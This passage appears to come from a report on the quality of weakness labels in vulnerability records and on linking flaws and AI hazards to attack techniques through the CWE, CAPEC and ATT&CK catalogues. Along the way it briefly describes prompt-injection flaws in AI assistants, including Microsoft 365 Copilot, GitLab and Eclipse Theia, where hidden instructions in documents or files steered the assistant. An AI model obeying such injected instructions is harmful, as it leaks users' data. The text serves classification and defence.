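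Label quality barely varied with a flaw's severity. The NVD label matched the tool's for 49% of critical flaws and 50% of medium ones, and the share of labels flagged stayed between 3.1% and 3.8% at every level. Of 241 flaws with a published exploit in the Exploit-DB collection, nine (3.73%) had flagged labels, about the same as the average. Only 39 flaws in the sample were in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, too few to give a useful rate. Severity and exploitation probably don't predict label quality because they depend on what an attacker can do with a flaw, whereas labelling it well depends on understanding its cause, which can be obscure even when the flaw is severe. An AI registry therefore can't get cleaner data by keeping only its most serious incidents.

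The organisation that issued the record was a much better guide, as the gap between Wordfence and Red Hat shows. The type of flaw also matters a great deal. For cross-site scripting, where an attacker gets a web page to run a malicious script, 89% of labels matched exactly, compared with only 18% for authorisation errors. Nong and colleagues did not adjust each organisation's figures for the type of flaw, so the figures can help readers decide which labels to check but should not be used to rank the organisations by skill.

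Organisations also differed far more in how precise their labels were than in how often they were wrong. None of Wordfence's 79 labels contradicted the evidence, but even an organisation with an average error rate would sometimes have no errors in so few records.

### Six error patterns

Nong and colleagues sorted the 434 confirmed mislabels into six patterns. In the most common, with 23.1% of the total, the label describes a consequence of the flaw instead of its cause. Their example is CVE-2026-26014, a flaw in software that encrypts messages with a method called AES-GCM. This method uses a nonce, a number that must never occur twice with the same key. The flaw does its damage in four steps:

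1. The software picks each nonce at random, without making sure that it is new.
2. Sooner or later a nonce repeats. With N possible nonces, a repeat becomes likely after roughly √N messages.
3. An attacker who captures two messages with the same key and nonce can calculate the secret that proves messages are genuine.
4. The attacker uses that secret to forge messages.

The NVD label is CWE-200, "Exposure of Sensitive Information", which fits step 3. The cause is the reuse of a nonce, which has its own entry, CWE-323. A simple way to choose between them is to consider what a programmer would have to change. Making every nonce unique would help, but restricting access to the secret would not, because the software never sends it to anyone. The labeller could have identified the cause without the code, since the description mentions "the reuse of a nonce".

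In the second pattern (21.3%), the label comes from the right family but is the wrong one within it. For example, the description of a flaw in the text editor Vim mentions only a "heap buffer overflow", and the NVD label is for an out-of-bounds write. But output from a memory-checking tool shows an out-of-bounds read, which the patch prevents. The mistake began with the description, which did not give a labeller enough information to tell whether the flaw was a read or a write.

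Another 19.5% of mislabels are for the wrong kind of injection, a flaw in which a program treats an attacker's data as instructions. One program ran text from a log file as Python code, but the flaw was labelled as injection into database queries. A further 15.3% are for the wrong kind of access control failure. In one case, people could take over an account by signing in through an outside service that gave the same email address. NIST chose "Missing Authentication", although the outside service did authenticate them. The record already had a better label from the CNA, "Improper Authentication".

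Labels that MITRE discourages and that are also in the wrong part of the catalogue account for 10.3%. For example, one record is labelled "Business Logic Errors", but its patch only adds a check on a language setting.

In the last pattern, accumulation (7.8%), someone adds an unsupported label to a record that already has a correct one, and nobody removes it. Nong and colleagues' example is CVE-2024-25639, a flaw in an AI chat application that let text from an untrusted document reach the user's browser through the model's answer and run there as a script. The CNA recorded two types of cross-site scripting, and NIST added CWE-77, command injection. Nong and colleagues count CWE-77 as wrong because no operating-system command was involved. But the label could be imprecise rather than wrong, because the description mentions prompt injection and MITRE's catalogue now places its prompt-injection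 weakness under CWE-77.

Most of the remaining mislabels concern files and paths. A registry could not correct all 434 mislabels with a short list of replacements, because they include 384 different pairs of wrong and right labels. The ten most common pairs account for only 11.5% of the mislabels. In 80.5% of the mislabels, the family was also wrong.

### Weakness types for AI systems

The CWE catalogue has 956 weaknesses, of which MITRE lists four as specific to AI. MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* includes:

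| Entry | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| CWE-1039 | A recognition system does not detect or handle inputs that someone has subtly altered to fool it |
| CWE-1426 | A product does not properly check the output of a generative model |
| CWE-1427 | A product builds prompts in such a way that the model cannot tell the developer's instructions from outside input |
| CWE-1434 | A product runs a generative model with insecure settings |

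MITRE created this group in April 2026, along with *General Software Weaknesses that Appear in Products*, a companion group of ordinary weaknesses often found in AI products. According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), version 5.0 of the catalogue, released on 28 October, added 16 weaknesses, but MITRE's list of changes shows nothing added to or removed from the AI-specific group.

There are so few entries because many reported AI flaws come from ordinary software mistakes that already have an entry, and because, as MITRE acknowledges, it is still difficult to separate attacks on AI from the weaknesses behind them. For example, CWE-1427 is officially named "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", but the page of that name in D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, gives "prompt injection" as a synonym. Prompt injection is something an attacker does, whereas a weakness is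 supposed to be a mistake in the product.

*Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page from CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident-response centre, listed 32 CVE records with this label as of early December 2026. Not all of them concern AI. One describes a flaw in IBM's operating system IBM i, where a program calls a library without specifying its location, so an attacker can supply a different one. vuln.today's *CWE-1427* lists a similar flaw in building-control software from Johnson Controls, which loads the attacker's file before the genuine one, and neither description mentions a language model.

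Both flaws would fit CWE-427, one of the two search-path weaknesses from the Git LFS case, so somebody probably typed an extra 1. A program that only checks whether a label exists would accept the number, and anyone counting prompt-injection flaws would include both.

### One AI assistant flaw, three possible labels

CVE-2025-32711 is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. In a one-sentence description, Microsoft attributes the flaw to "Ai command injection", which allowed an unauthorised attacker to disclose information over a network.

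Microsoft first labelled CVE-2025-32711 as CWE-77, command injection, according to the change log in Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the record at Spain's national cybersecurity institute, still has that label. In the current record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft has replaced it with the broader CWE-74, which covers injection of any kind. Microsoft chose the broader label even though MITRE had added CWE-1427 in version 4.16, before Microsoft published the flaw. NIST has not added a weakness label of its own.

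A person labelling this flaw in everyday language might choose "data leak", "prompt injection" or "missing permission check". The first describes the result, the second the attack method, and the third the weakness that the attack exploits.

"Data leak" describes the consequence. Customers can learn from it what they may have lost, and it matches Microsoft's title for the record, "Information Disclosure Vulnerability". But it would also describe a misdirected email, so it is little help in choosing a defence.

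The category "prompt injection" describes a technique, so a security team knows from it what the attacker did and what to test for. But the same technique can cause a leak in one product, delete a file in another and have no effect in a third, depending on what the assistant can do.

"Missing permission check" would tell a developer where to start, but it may not be the right cause. An assistant usually acts with its user's permissions, so every file it opened could have passed an ordinary check. The product may instead have lacked a limit on what outside text could make the assistant do, or a check on where its output went. Microsoft's sentence has too little detail to tell which explanation is right, and outsiders have no patch to examine because Copilot runs on Microsoft's own servers.

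CWE-1427 is not certain to be the right category, although it looks like the obvious one. According to the mapping advice reproduced by CIRCL, another type may be needed when a product builds prompts from third-party sources that it should not have trusted. This can happen in indirect prompt injection, where the instructions are hidden in something the assistant reads, such as a web page. On the public evidence, CWE-74 is imprecise but not wrong.

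Other vendors have labelled similar flaws differently. In GitLab, a software development platform, an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. GCVE's *CWE-1427* lists that flaw under CWE-1427. The programming tool Eclipse Theia accepted instructions from files in a malicious project, and GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists that flaw under both CWE-1427 and CWE-829, which covers the use of functions from an untrusted source. GCVE's *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists a flaw in Word's version of Copilot under CWE-77, Microsoft's older choice. Anyone searching for CWE-1427 would find the GitLab and Theia flaws but miss both Copilot flaws.

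The cause of a vulnerability can reasonably be ignored when deciding whether to accept a report, but it matters when choosing a repair. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) describes the view that a leak of sensitive data is a vulnerability whether it happens through a database query or a language model. But developers can largely prevent database injection by keeping commands and data separate, while there is no equally reliable way to do this in current language models.

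Piao and colleagues also studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, and their results suggest that reporters have a reason to emphasise consequences. Flaws defined by the security goal they violate, such as data leaks, were in scope in 91% of the policies that addressed them. The figure was 71% for prompt injection and 27% for jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safety rules. A vendor may therefore be more likely to accept a report that calls the flaw a data leak. If reporters choose categories for this reason, a registry that copies their choices will have too many data leaks and too few of the techniques behind them.

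The other error patterns could easily appear in AI registries too. These are invented examples:

| Pattern | Possible mistake in an AI registry |
|---|---|
| Consequence for cause | "Data leak" for an assistant that obeyed instructions hidden in an email |
| Wrong member of the family | Direct prompt injection, when the instructions came from a web page |
| Wrong kind of injection | Only "prompt injection", when the product also ran the model's output as a system command |
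| Confused access control | "Missing login" for an agent whose user had logged in but had not approved the action |
| Discouraged general label | "Unsafe AI" or "misuse" |
| Accumulation | Five tags from five reviewers, two of them unsupported |

### A labelling procedure

Much of this confusion comes from making different kinds of fact share a field. An AI registry can avoid it by giving cause, technique and harm a field each. The Copilot flaw would then look like this:

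| Field | Entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | An injection weakness (CWE-74); specific mistake unknown | Microsoft's label and description |
| Technique | Prompt injection | "Ai command injection" in the description |
| Harm | Disclosure of information | Title and description |

The CVE format already has some of this separation, but its field names can be misleading. Amazon's November 2026 record for a flaw in its coding tool Kiro Web, reproduced by CIRCL, lists two weakness types in one field and two CAPEC attack patterns in another. The field with the attack patterns is called "impacts", so a reader might expect it to describe the harm.

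With separate fields in place, a labeller could work in this order:

1. Record the harm, using only what the evidence shows to have happened or to be possible.
2. Record the technique, or "no attacker" if there was none.
3. Find the cause by considering what the developer would have to change. Choose the most specific entry that the evidence supports. If the evidence supports only a general entry, use that and note what is unknown.
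4. Read the chosen entry's full definition, including what it excludes, and check that its number and name match. This would probably have caught the two search-path flaws under CWE-1427.
5. Note the evidence, the labeller and the date. Before adding a label to an existing record, review the old ones and withdraw any that the evidence does not support, keeping them in the record's history.

A second person should then label a random sample of the records without seeing the first person's choices. The simplest measure is the share of records on which the two agree, but this can look high when one category is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

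κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement, and p_e is the share expected if both people assigned their labels at random while keeping their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Suppose two people label the cause of 100 incidents. Each chooses "untrusted instructions" for 70, "missing permission check" for 20 and "other" for 10, and they agree on 80. The agreement expected by chance is 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.54) / 0.46, or about 0.57. Nong and colleagues reached 0.84 when two of them sorted test cases into three groups. To match that, the pair would have to agree on about 93 incidents. With 100 incidents, kappa has a margin of error of about 0.17 either way, so small changes from one month to the next are weak evidence that agreement has changed.

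The registry should publish a kappa for each field, because people may usually agree about harm but rarely about cause. It should also sort the disagreements by type. If one person chose "injection" and the other "prompt injection", the more specific label may only need better evidence. If one chose "prompt injection" and the other "missing permission check", they have read the incident differently, or the definitions are unclear.

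Two labellers can agree and both be wrong. If a record says only "information disclosure", both will probably record a data leak as the cause, though the leak may be the result of some other flaw. For part of the sample, the second labeller should look for evidence beyond the record, such as the developer's account, a researcher's technical report or the full exchange with the model.

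## Tracing flaws to attacks through existing catalogues

The Git LFS flaw has a chain of links from its weakness label to two ATT&CK techniques. Most flaws have no complete chain to any technique. Published figures put the share that have one at between 0.2% and about a third, and most of the difference comes from how the researchers counted.

### Coverage of entries and coverage of paths

Coverage is the share of entries of one kind that have at least one link to an entry of another kind. A database can have many links and still have poor coverage. *Towards automation of threat modeling based on a semantic model* (Brazhuk, 2021) combined ATT&CK, CAPEC, CWE and a small part of CVE in one database. It had 1,187 links between attack patterns and weaknesses, but only 325 of its 945 weaknesses (34%) had any such link. Those 325 had between three and four links each on average.

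Path coverage is the share of entries in the first catalogue of a chain that can be traced to the last. It stays level or drops as catalogues are added to the end of the chain, because an entry must reach the second catalogue before it can reach the third. Othman and colleagues found such a drop on MITRE's own pages, where only 610 of the 1,405 CVE records given as examples of weaknesses lead on to a technique.

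Path coverage falls more steeply when each entry has fewer links. In Brazhuk's data, 34% of weaknesses had a link to an attack pattern, and 20% of attack patterns had a link to a technique. If each linked weakness had one pattern, and the patterns with techniques were distributed at random, about 7% of all weaknesses would lead to a technique (0.34 × 0.20). If each had four patterns, the probability that at least one led to a technique would be 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, and path coverage would rise to about 20% (0.34 × 0.59).

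These are only illustrations, since links aren't distributed at random, but a software team that tried Brazhuk's database got a similar result when it looked up the top five entries in MITRE's list of the most dangerous weaknesses. Only the very general CWE-20, "Improper Input Validation", led to any technique. Cross-site scripting, operating-system command injection and two kinds of memory error led to none.

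Someone who has just found a flaw wants to know which attacks it permits, while someone investigating a break-in starts with the attack and looks for the flaw. Othman (2026), in *Predicting Known Vulnerabilities from Attack Descriptions Using Sentence Transformers*, argues that news of an attack often comes before any official disclosure of the flaw behind it. The same set of links can serve one of these people much better than the other. For example, links between a single technique and thousands of flaws cover many flaws but only one technique.

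### Why the published counts differ

In *Cybersecurity Defenses* (2024), Othman, Rossi and Russo traced 685 of 295,604 CVE records to a technique. In *NEXUS* (2026), Khodayarseresht, Majumdar and colleagues traced 92,632, using a system of the same name.

| Study | Source of the links from flaws to weaknesses | CVE records that reach a technique | Techniques that reach a CVE record |
|---|---|---|---|
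| Othman and colleagues, 2024 | Example flaws on MITRE's weakness pages | 685 of 295,604 (0.2%) | 100 of 625 (16%) |
| Othman and colleagues, 2025 | The same | 610 of about 295,600 (0.2%) | 100 of 625 (16%) |
| Khodayarseresht and colleagues, 2026 | Weakness labels in the NVD's records | 92,632 of about 276,000 (34%) | 141 of 656 (21%) |

The second column explains most of the gap. MITRE's weakness pages list only a small selection of flaws as examples, so the studies that relied on them left out nearly every flaw before tracing any links to attacks. Their 0.2% fairly describes what a reader can find by starting from an attack and clicking through MITRE's pages, but it is of very little use for estimating how many flaws have a usable weakness label.

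The last column varies far less. NEXUS reached about 135 times as many CVE records as the 2024 study, but only 41 more techniques. Better links at the start of the chain bring in more flaws, but all of them still have to pass through the same few links between CAPEC and ATT&CK.

When an attack pattern has no linked technique, NEXUS uses the techniques linked to the broader pattern above it. Khodayarseresht and colleagues illustrate this with CVE-2024-4985, a flaw that let an attacker forge a sign-in message to GitHub Enterprise Server and become an administrator. Its weakness label leads to the pattern for reflection attacks, in which an attacker sends a system's own authentication challenge back to it. That pattern has no linked technique, so NEXUS moves up to "Authentication Abuse", which links to T1548 ("Abuse Elevation Control Mechanism"). However, nothing in the flaw's description involves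 reflection. The best-fitting technique, T1606 ("Forge Web Credentials"), is not on this path, so NEXUS has to add it later with a language model.

*ThreatCompass* (Krijnen, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of CVE records with any technique at under 20%, compared with a third in NEXUS. Borrowing probably also explains part of this difference.

Even studies from the same group can be hard to compare. The 2025 study by Othman and colleagues links 86 of 559 attack patterns to CVE records, while the group's 2024 study reports 177. The higher figure may include patterns that have a technique but no example flaw, although the 2024 study presents all 177 as linked to vulnerability reports. A registry that publishes a coverage figure should therefore state where each kind of link came from, which end the count started from, and whether the count includes borrowed links.

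### How a chain breaks

A chain can fail at its first step if the record has no weakness label, which is common among old flaws. According to *ThreatLinker* (Ciavotta, Palma and colleagues, 2025), very few of the earliest CVE records have a label, and the labelled share in those years peaked at around 20%, in 2003.

Other chains break because only one of two catalogues contains the link. When Brazhuk compared ATT&CK and CAPEC, ATT&CK's files had 157 links to CAPEC, and CAPEC's files had 148 links to ATT&CK. Counting each link once, regardless of direction, gave 204 links, of which 101 were in both catalogues, 56 only in ATT&CK and 47 only in CAPEC. A program that read only CAPEC's files would have missed more than a quarter of the links. CAPEC and CWE matched much better, with about 94% of their links in both catalogues.

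Adding inverse links takes a few lines of code and no staff time, so any registry can do it. But it also copies mistakes. The CWE-427 page has a mistyped number that points to a WordPress plugin instead of Git LFS, and adding the inverse link would give the plugin a false weakness label.

A generic label breaks the chain less obviously, because the links exist and a measure of coverage would count the flaw as a success, but the links don't help identify the attack. Ciavotta and colleagues found CVE-2021-22986, a flaw in F5's BIG-IP network equipment, under CWE-20. That weakness is linked to many attack patterns, from parameter injection to HTTP response splitting, and nothing in the chain shows which one applies.

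The route also depends on CAPEC, which MITRE seems not to have updated since it released version 3.9 in January 2023. Khodayarseresht and colleagues were still using that version in 2025, and the number of active patterns was 559 in both of Othman's studies and in Ciavotta's. By contrast, ATT&CK has had two large releases in 2026. CAPEC 3.9 cannot link to techniques added after January 2023, so unless ATT&CK's files supply those links, the share of techniques with a link falls with each release that adds techniques.

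Systems built on the chain also go out of date. Defense Evasion was the tactic with the largest share of flaws in NEXUS's data, at 31.6%, and MITRE split it up two months after the paper was presented. An AI registry that links its hazards to techniques through somebody else's catalogue depends on that catalogue in the same way, and should at least check when it last changed.

### Chains that lead to too many techniques

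A chain can also have the opposite fault and connect a flaw to too many attack techniques. Høst, Lison and Moonen (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Predict the Impact of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Using LLMs*, describe BRON, a database by Hemberg and colleagues that joins the same catalogues and lets users follow every link in both directions. Simonetto and Bosch later built a similar database with stricter conditions on which weaknesses could connect. Høst and colleagues report that, in one of Simonetto and Bosch's examples, BRON returned 84 techniques and the stricter database returned two. If those two are the right ones, a defender using BRON would have had to read about 82 irrelevant techniques.

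The number grows so quickly because each step multiplies the last. A weakness with ten attack patterns, each with three techniques, links every flaw with that label to up to 30 techniques. The list is the same for all of these flaws because the chain uses only a flaw's label. Two flaws of the same type, one in a web browser and one in a factory controller, would appear open to identical attacks.

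Some long lists have a different cause, which is that nobody has defined what the link means. MITRE's methodology for mapping CVE records to ATT&CK distinguishes three relations:

- the exploitation technique, which is how the attacker uses the flaw
- the primary impact, which is what the attacker gains directly
- the secondary impact, which is what the attacker can do next

For a product that sends passwords unencrypted, for example, the exploitation technique is listening to network traffic, the primary impact is obtaining the passwords, and the secondary impact is logging in with them. Secondary impacts are open-ended, because an attacker who controls a machine can do almost anything with it.

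NEXUS does not separate these relations. One test case was CVE-2025-61882, a flaw in Oracle's business software whose description says little except that an attacker can take over a component through the network. The suggestions included finding out what software is installed, sending data out automatically and stopping services. These are plausible after a takeover, but equally plausible for any other flaw that allows one. For a flaw in the backup program Druva inSync, NEXUS suggested 38 techniques, and the researchers judged 36 correct. The techniques were linked to 732 rules for detecting attacks. A security team could hardly use that many for one flaw, however accurate they are.

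MITRE's own mappings are much shorter. The data that Høst and colleagues used contain 806 links for 296 flaws, or fewer than three per flaw. An AI registry will also have to choose how many links to include. If an assistant can leak email, its entry could have one link to prompt injection, or dozens to everything a criminal might do with the stolen email. If the registry records the type of relation with each link, it can include them all, and readers can filter out the secondary impacts.

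### How language models predict missing links

Since the catalogues leave so many gaps, several groups have tried to predict the missing links from the text of the entries. They score the results mainly by precision, the share of suggested links that are right, and recall, the share of right links that the model finds. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

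#### Matching sentences

Othman and colleagues used models that turn a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They scored the similarity between every technique's description and every CVE description from 0 to 100, and predicted a link wherever the score was above 60. The best of 14 models had a precision of 84.0%, a recall of 94.7% and an F1 of 89.0%.

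These scores are less impressive than they seem because the study scored each technique as a whole rather than each link between a technique and a flaw. A technique counted as correct if at least one of its predicted flaws was on record, no matter how many others the model suggested. If a technique had recorded flaws but the model suggested only different ones, the study's definitions excluded the technique from the score instead of counting an error. A model could therefore get perfect recall by suggesting something every time. Two of the 14 models had 100% recall, and their F1 was still 79.9%.

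The researchers also measured individual links. On average, the best model found 56% of a technique's recorded flaws, and 61% of the flaws it suggested were on record. Its best result was for the theft of web session cookies, where it suggested 150 flaws and found 124 of the 125 on record.

ThreatLinker, a system by Ciavotta and colleagues, predicts attack patterns instead of techniques and adds a search for shared keywords. Its score gives keywords a weight of 0.7 and similarity of meaning 0.3, which works well for specialised vocabulary. For one old flaw, a buffer overflow through the environment variable HOME, ThreatLinker ranked the pattern "Buffer Overflow via Environment Variables" first, while two models that compare only meaning ranked it 60th.

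ThreatLinker was tested on 223 pairs of flaws and attack patterns. Two experts judged each pair separately, and two supervisors settled the disagreements. The best version placed over 70% of the correct patterns in its top ten. The experts chose varied examples because random sampling kept producing cross-site scripting and database injection, so the result may not hold for the flaws reported in an ordinary month.

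#### Following MITRE's rules and learning from examples

Høst and colleagues' system, TRIAGE, uses a large language model in two ways. First, the model answers questions from MITRE's methodology, such as whether the user has to open a malicious file, and a program looks up the techniques that MITRE's tables list for each answer. Second, the model receives a list of all techniques, along with flaws already linked to techniques, and ranks the ten most likely. The program then merges the two lists, replacing the lowest-ranked of the ten with any techniques that appear only in the first list.

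The researchers kept a fifth of MITRE's 296 labelled flaws for testing. Attackers had exploited all 296. The table shows the share of recorded techniques that TRIAGE, using the model GPT-4o-mini, placed near the top of its list.

| Relation | In the top five | In the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation technique | 73% | 82% |
| Primary impact | 52% | 77% |
| Secondary impact | 20% | 80% |

TRIAGE is best at the relation closest to the flaw's description. For secondary impacts, its list usually includes the right answer, but too far down to be much use.

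The examples mattered more than the rules. MITRE's rules alone found 72% of exploitation techniques, but only one suggestion in five was correct. In a separate test on 100 flaws, the model placed 75% of exploitation techniques in its top ten when given 235 examples, 65% with 30, and 42% with none. This is encouraging for an AI registry because a small team could make a few hundred careful links by hand, which would improve later suggestions.

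Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. TRIAGE took about 50 seconds and seven cents per flaw. At that rate, processing the 17,000 records received each month in late 2026 would cost about $1,200 a month. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and current models would probably do better.

#### Training on the chain itself

Khodayarseresht and colleagues had far more data, because they used the chain to label it. NEXUS was built in four steps:

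1. A program follows the links from each CVE record to its techniques, which gives 92,632 flaws with labels for 141 techniques.
2. A small language model picks out the parts of each description that concern an attack and drops the rest, such as version histories.
3. GPT-4o-mini checks the labels and considers 67 more techniques that are common in real attacks but missing from the chain. This took about 6.9 million questions and cost $607.
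4. Another model rewords descriptions to provide more examples of rare techniques, and a classifier then learns to predict the labels.

The best classifier reached an F1 of 97.94% on NEXUS's own data, but that test shared a good deal of text with the training data. The score was 89.31% on 10,000 flaws with little overlap and 70.48% on 3,381 flaws with none. The last figure is the best guide to how NEXUS would do on a new flaw.

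Even that test used labels from the chain and from GPT-4o-mini. This made the comparison with other systems circular, and GPT-4o-mini alone had a recall of exactly 100% because its output had been used to make the labels. The researchers checked the labels of only ten flaws by hand. Their counts add up to 96 wrong labels out of 426, or about 23%, though ten flaws are too few for a firm estimate.

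NEXUS initially had an F1 of 21.05% on an outside set of 303 flaws. Its score rose to 67.30% after three rounds in which the researchers corrected its answers for 50 flaws per round. Some of that gain may come from the corrected flaws themselves. The outside set also covers only the initial exploitation, so many of the follow-on techniques that NEXUS suggests count as errors.

### When a "wrong" suggestion is right

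All these tests treat a link as wrong if it is missing from the reference data. But researchers build these models because the data lack many correct links, so the tests penalise a model when it finds one of those links.

Suppose a model suggests ten links and four are on record. The other six count as errors, and precision is 40%. If someone then checks the six and finds that three are correct, the real precision is 70%. In general, if p is the measured precision and v is the share of unrecorded suggestions that are correct:

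corrected precision = p + (1 − p) × v

Two of the studies did such a check. Othman and colleagues reviewed the unrecorded flaws their best model suggested. Khodayarseresht and colleagues ran NEXUS on about 81 pages of reports about the hacking group APT42, compared the results with MITRE's list of the group's techniques, and went back to the reports to look for the rest.

| Check | Suggestions | On record | Unrecorded but judged correct | Precision before | Precision after |
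|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence matching | 2,230 | 1,796 | 275 of 434 | 80.5% | 92.9% |
| NEXUS on APT42 | 121 | 20 | 55 of 101 | 16.5% | 62.0% |

In both checks, more than half of the apparent errors turned out to be reasonable. The correction is much larger for NEXUS because so few of its suggestions were already on record. Most of its suggestions were right, but anyone who looked only at the first score would have rejected it.

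The corrected figures are probably too generous, though. In the sentence-matching study, two of the authors checked the links and accepted those where the two descriptions clearly matched in meaning. This test is close to what the model measures, and passing it doesn't establish that an attacker could use the technique on the flaw. One accepted link connects CVE-2020-3452 with the theft of data from shared network drives, but the flaw let attackers read files through the web interface of Cisco firewalls, which is rather different. However, the authors report that MITRE later added this link and two others for the same technique independently.

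Neither check tested whether the links already on record were correct, so a suggestion that matched a wrong link, such as the one to the WordPress plugin, still counted as correct. Recall is even less reliable after such a review. For APT42 it rose from 83% to 95%, but the newly accepted techniques all came from NEXUS's suggestions, and the calculation left out any technique that both NEXUS and MITRE had missed.

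The reference data can also be uneven. In MITRE's labels for exploited flaws, 180 of the 296 flaws have no secondary impact and 19 have more than three. According to its description, one flaw in VMware's vRealize software let attackers steal administrators' passwords, yet MITRE's record lists no impact. TRIAGE suggested several plausible impacts for it, which lowered its score. Another flaw has twelve recorded secondary impacts, one of them listed twice, and Høst and colleagues could not derive any of them from the description. A model can't be expected to match labels that depend on information missing from its input.

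A registry can test a model more fairly by mixing a random sample of its suggested links with recorded links and random pairs, then having two people judge them all without knowing where each came from. The recorded links show how good the existing data are, and the random pairs give a rough estimate of how many correct links both the model and the records have missed. If correct links are very rare among random pairs, the registry will need to draw those pairs from likely candidates, or the reviewers will spend their time rejecting obvious mismatches.

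### Choosing between direct links and inferred chains

Linking hazards to attack techniques through shared categories takes less work than linking them directly. Linking 500 hazards directly to 100 techniques means considering 50,000 pairs. If the registry instead sorts the hazards into 20 causes and links the causes to techniques, there are 500 × 20 + 20 × 100 = 12,000 pairs to consider. A new technique then has to be compared with 20 causes instead of 500 hazards.

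This saving reduces accuracy, because every hazard with the same cause gets the same techniques and errors build up with each link. If each link in a chain of three is right 80% of the time, and the errors are independent, the whole chain is right only about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). Even three correct links can join a flaw to an attack that doesn't work on it, as happened with Git LFS.

Chains make sense for CVE because nobody could compare hundreds of thousands of flaws with each technique. Most AI registries are small enough to use a better method, in which a chain or a language model finds candidates and a person approves each direct link. If a model listed the ten most likely techniques for each of 500 hazards, reviewers would need about 42 hours to judge the 5,000 pairs at half a minute each. If the model performed as well as TRIAGE did on exploitation techniques, its lists would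 still miss nearly a fifth of the links, and the rate for AI hazards could be higher. The random sample described above would help estimate that rate.

### Labelling links as proposed or checked

Readers can only judge a link if they know where it came from. In the database behind ThreatCompass, a tool that scans software projects for security problems, Krijnen and colleagues mark every link as taken from existing data or inferred by a model. Each inferred link is also labelled with the model's name and a confidence score.

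This is a good start, but it leaves out whether anyone has checked the link. That needs a field of its own, because a person may have approved a machine's suggestion, and nobody may have looked at a link copied from MITRE for years. Here is how a registry could record the connection between the Git LFS flaw and the first technique in its chain:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Link | CVE-2022-24826 to T1574.007 |
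| Relation | Exploitation technique |
| Origin | Inferred through CWE-426 and CAPEC-38 |
| Model and confidence | None |
| Status | Rejected by a person |
| Reason | The technique needs a malicious file in a PATH folder; this flaw needs one in the repository |
| Reviewer and date | Name of the reviewer and day of the decision |

The status could be "proposed", "accepted" or "rejected". Rejected links are worth keeping, hidden from ordinary readers, so that the next model doesn't suggest them to reviewers again. Storing the intermediate steps lets staff find every inferred link that depends on CAPEC-38 if that entry changes. A path made of several links should count as checked only if a person has judged whether its two ends are related, since approving each step separately would have let this path through.

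A model's confidence score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean that nine in ten such links are correct. The registry can check this by grouping past suggestions by score and calculating what share of each group its reviewers accepted. Until then, the score is useful for sorting the queue, but readers should not treat it as a probability.

Corrections can also spread from one entry to another. When an analyst added a link from the GitHub Enterprise Server flaw to the forging of SAML tokens, a type of sign-in credential, NEXUS stored the correction and applied it to a similar flaw after the change passed a check by a second language model. Because a person made only the first link, the registry should label the second as a proposal until somebody has read that flaw's record too.

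## Linking AI hazards to attack techniques

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as something that somebody can exploit, so it makes sense to look for an attack technique for every CVE record. AI registries also list hazards for which no attack technique could exist, such as a chatbot that gives an honest user the wrong drug dose. A registry's staff should therefore check whether a hazard needs an attacker before they search ATLAS for a match.

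### Testing whether a hazard needs an attacker

This test has three possible results, because some hazards can happen either way.

| Attacker | Example | What to link the hazard to |
|---|---|---|
| Required | Somebody copies a commercial model by sending it large numbers of queries | An attack technique |
| Possible | A model reveals personal data that it memorised in training | A technique and, separately, a cause |
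| None | A scoring system loses accuracy as the population changes | A cause or a failure path |

The easiest answer to overlook is "possible", which applies when a hazard can occur with or without an attack. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes models that reproduce names, addresses and medical records by accident, and attackers who write prompts to extract private data. If a registry links leaks of private data only to the attack, a company might filter hostile prompts but do nothing about accidental leaks.

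### How many listed hazards could have a technique

The MIT AI Risk Repository allows a rough estimate because its researchers code risks by intent. They call a risk intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, unintentional if the outcome is unexpected, and "other" if the original document does not specify intent. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,725 risks from 74 documents. Of these risks, the researchers could code 1,480 by cause. They coded 35% as intentional and 35% as unintentional, which leaves about 30% as "other".

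About 520 entries are classed as intentional, but many of these have no attacker. The goal may be an employer's, such as saving money by automating jobs, or the AI system's own. The 2024 preprint, whose data run to March 2025 and cover 1,612 risks, gives the intentional share for each subdomain. Multiplying that by the subdomain's share of all entries shows how the intentional risks are distributed across subdomains.

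| Group of MIT subdomains | Intentional entries, as a share of all entries | Who is acting on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy, and attacks on AI systems (2.1, 2.2) | 6% | Mostly attackers |
| Misuse of AI for propaganda, weapons, cyberattacks or fraud (4.1–4.3) | 14% | People using AI against others |
| AI pursuing its own goals, and dangerous capabilities (7.1, 7.2) | 6% | Mostly the AI system |
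| All others | 8% | Employers, companies, states and others |
| Total | 34% | |

Only the first two rows have attackers in the usual sense. They make up about 20% of entries, or roughly 290 of the 1,480 if the proportions have not changed. ATLAS mainly covers the first row, which has only about 90 entries. A fraudster who uses a chatbot to write convincing emails is not attacking the chatbot, so a technique for that hazard is more likely to be in ATT&CK or F3, MITRE's framework for fraud.

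The true share could be much higher than 20%. Some of the "other" entries must involve attackers, and if all of them did, the share would be about half. An attacker can also exploit a hazard that the original document presents as an accident. For example, only 5% of the entries on lack of capability or robustness are coded as intentional, but the inputs that make a system fail can be hostile as well as noisy. Slattery and colleagues have not tested whether outsiders would assign the same codes. The entries also come from overlapping documents, so a hazard that appears in many of them is counted many times.

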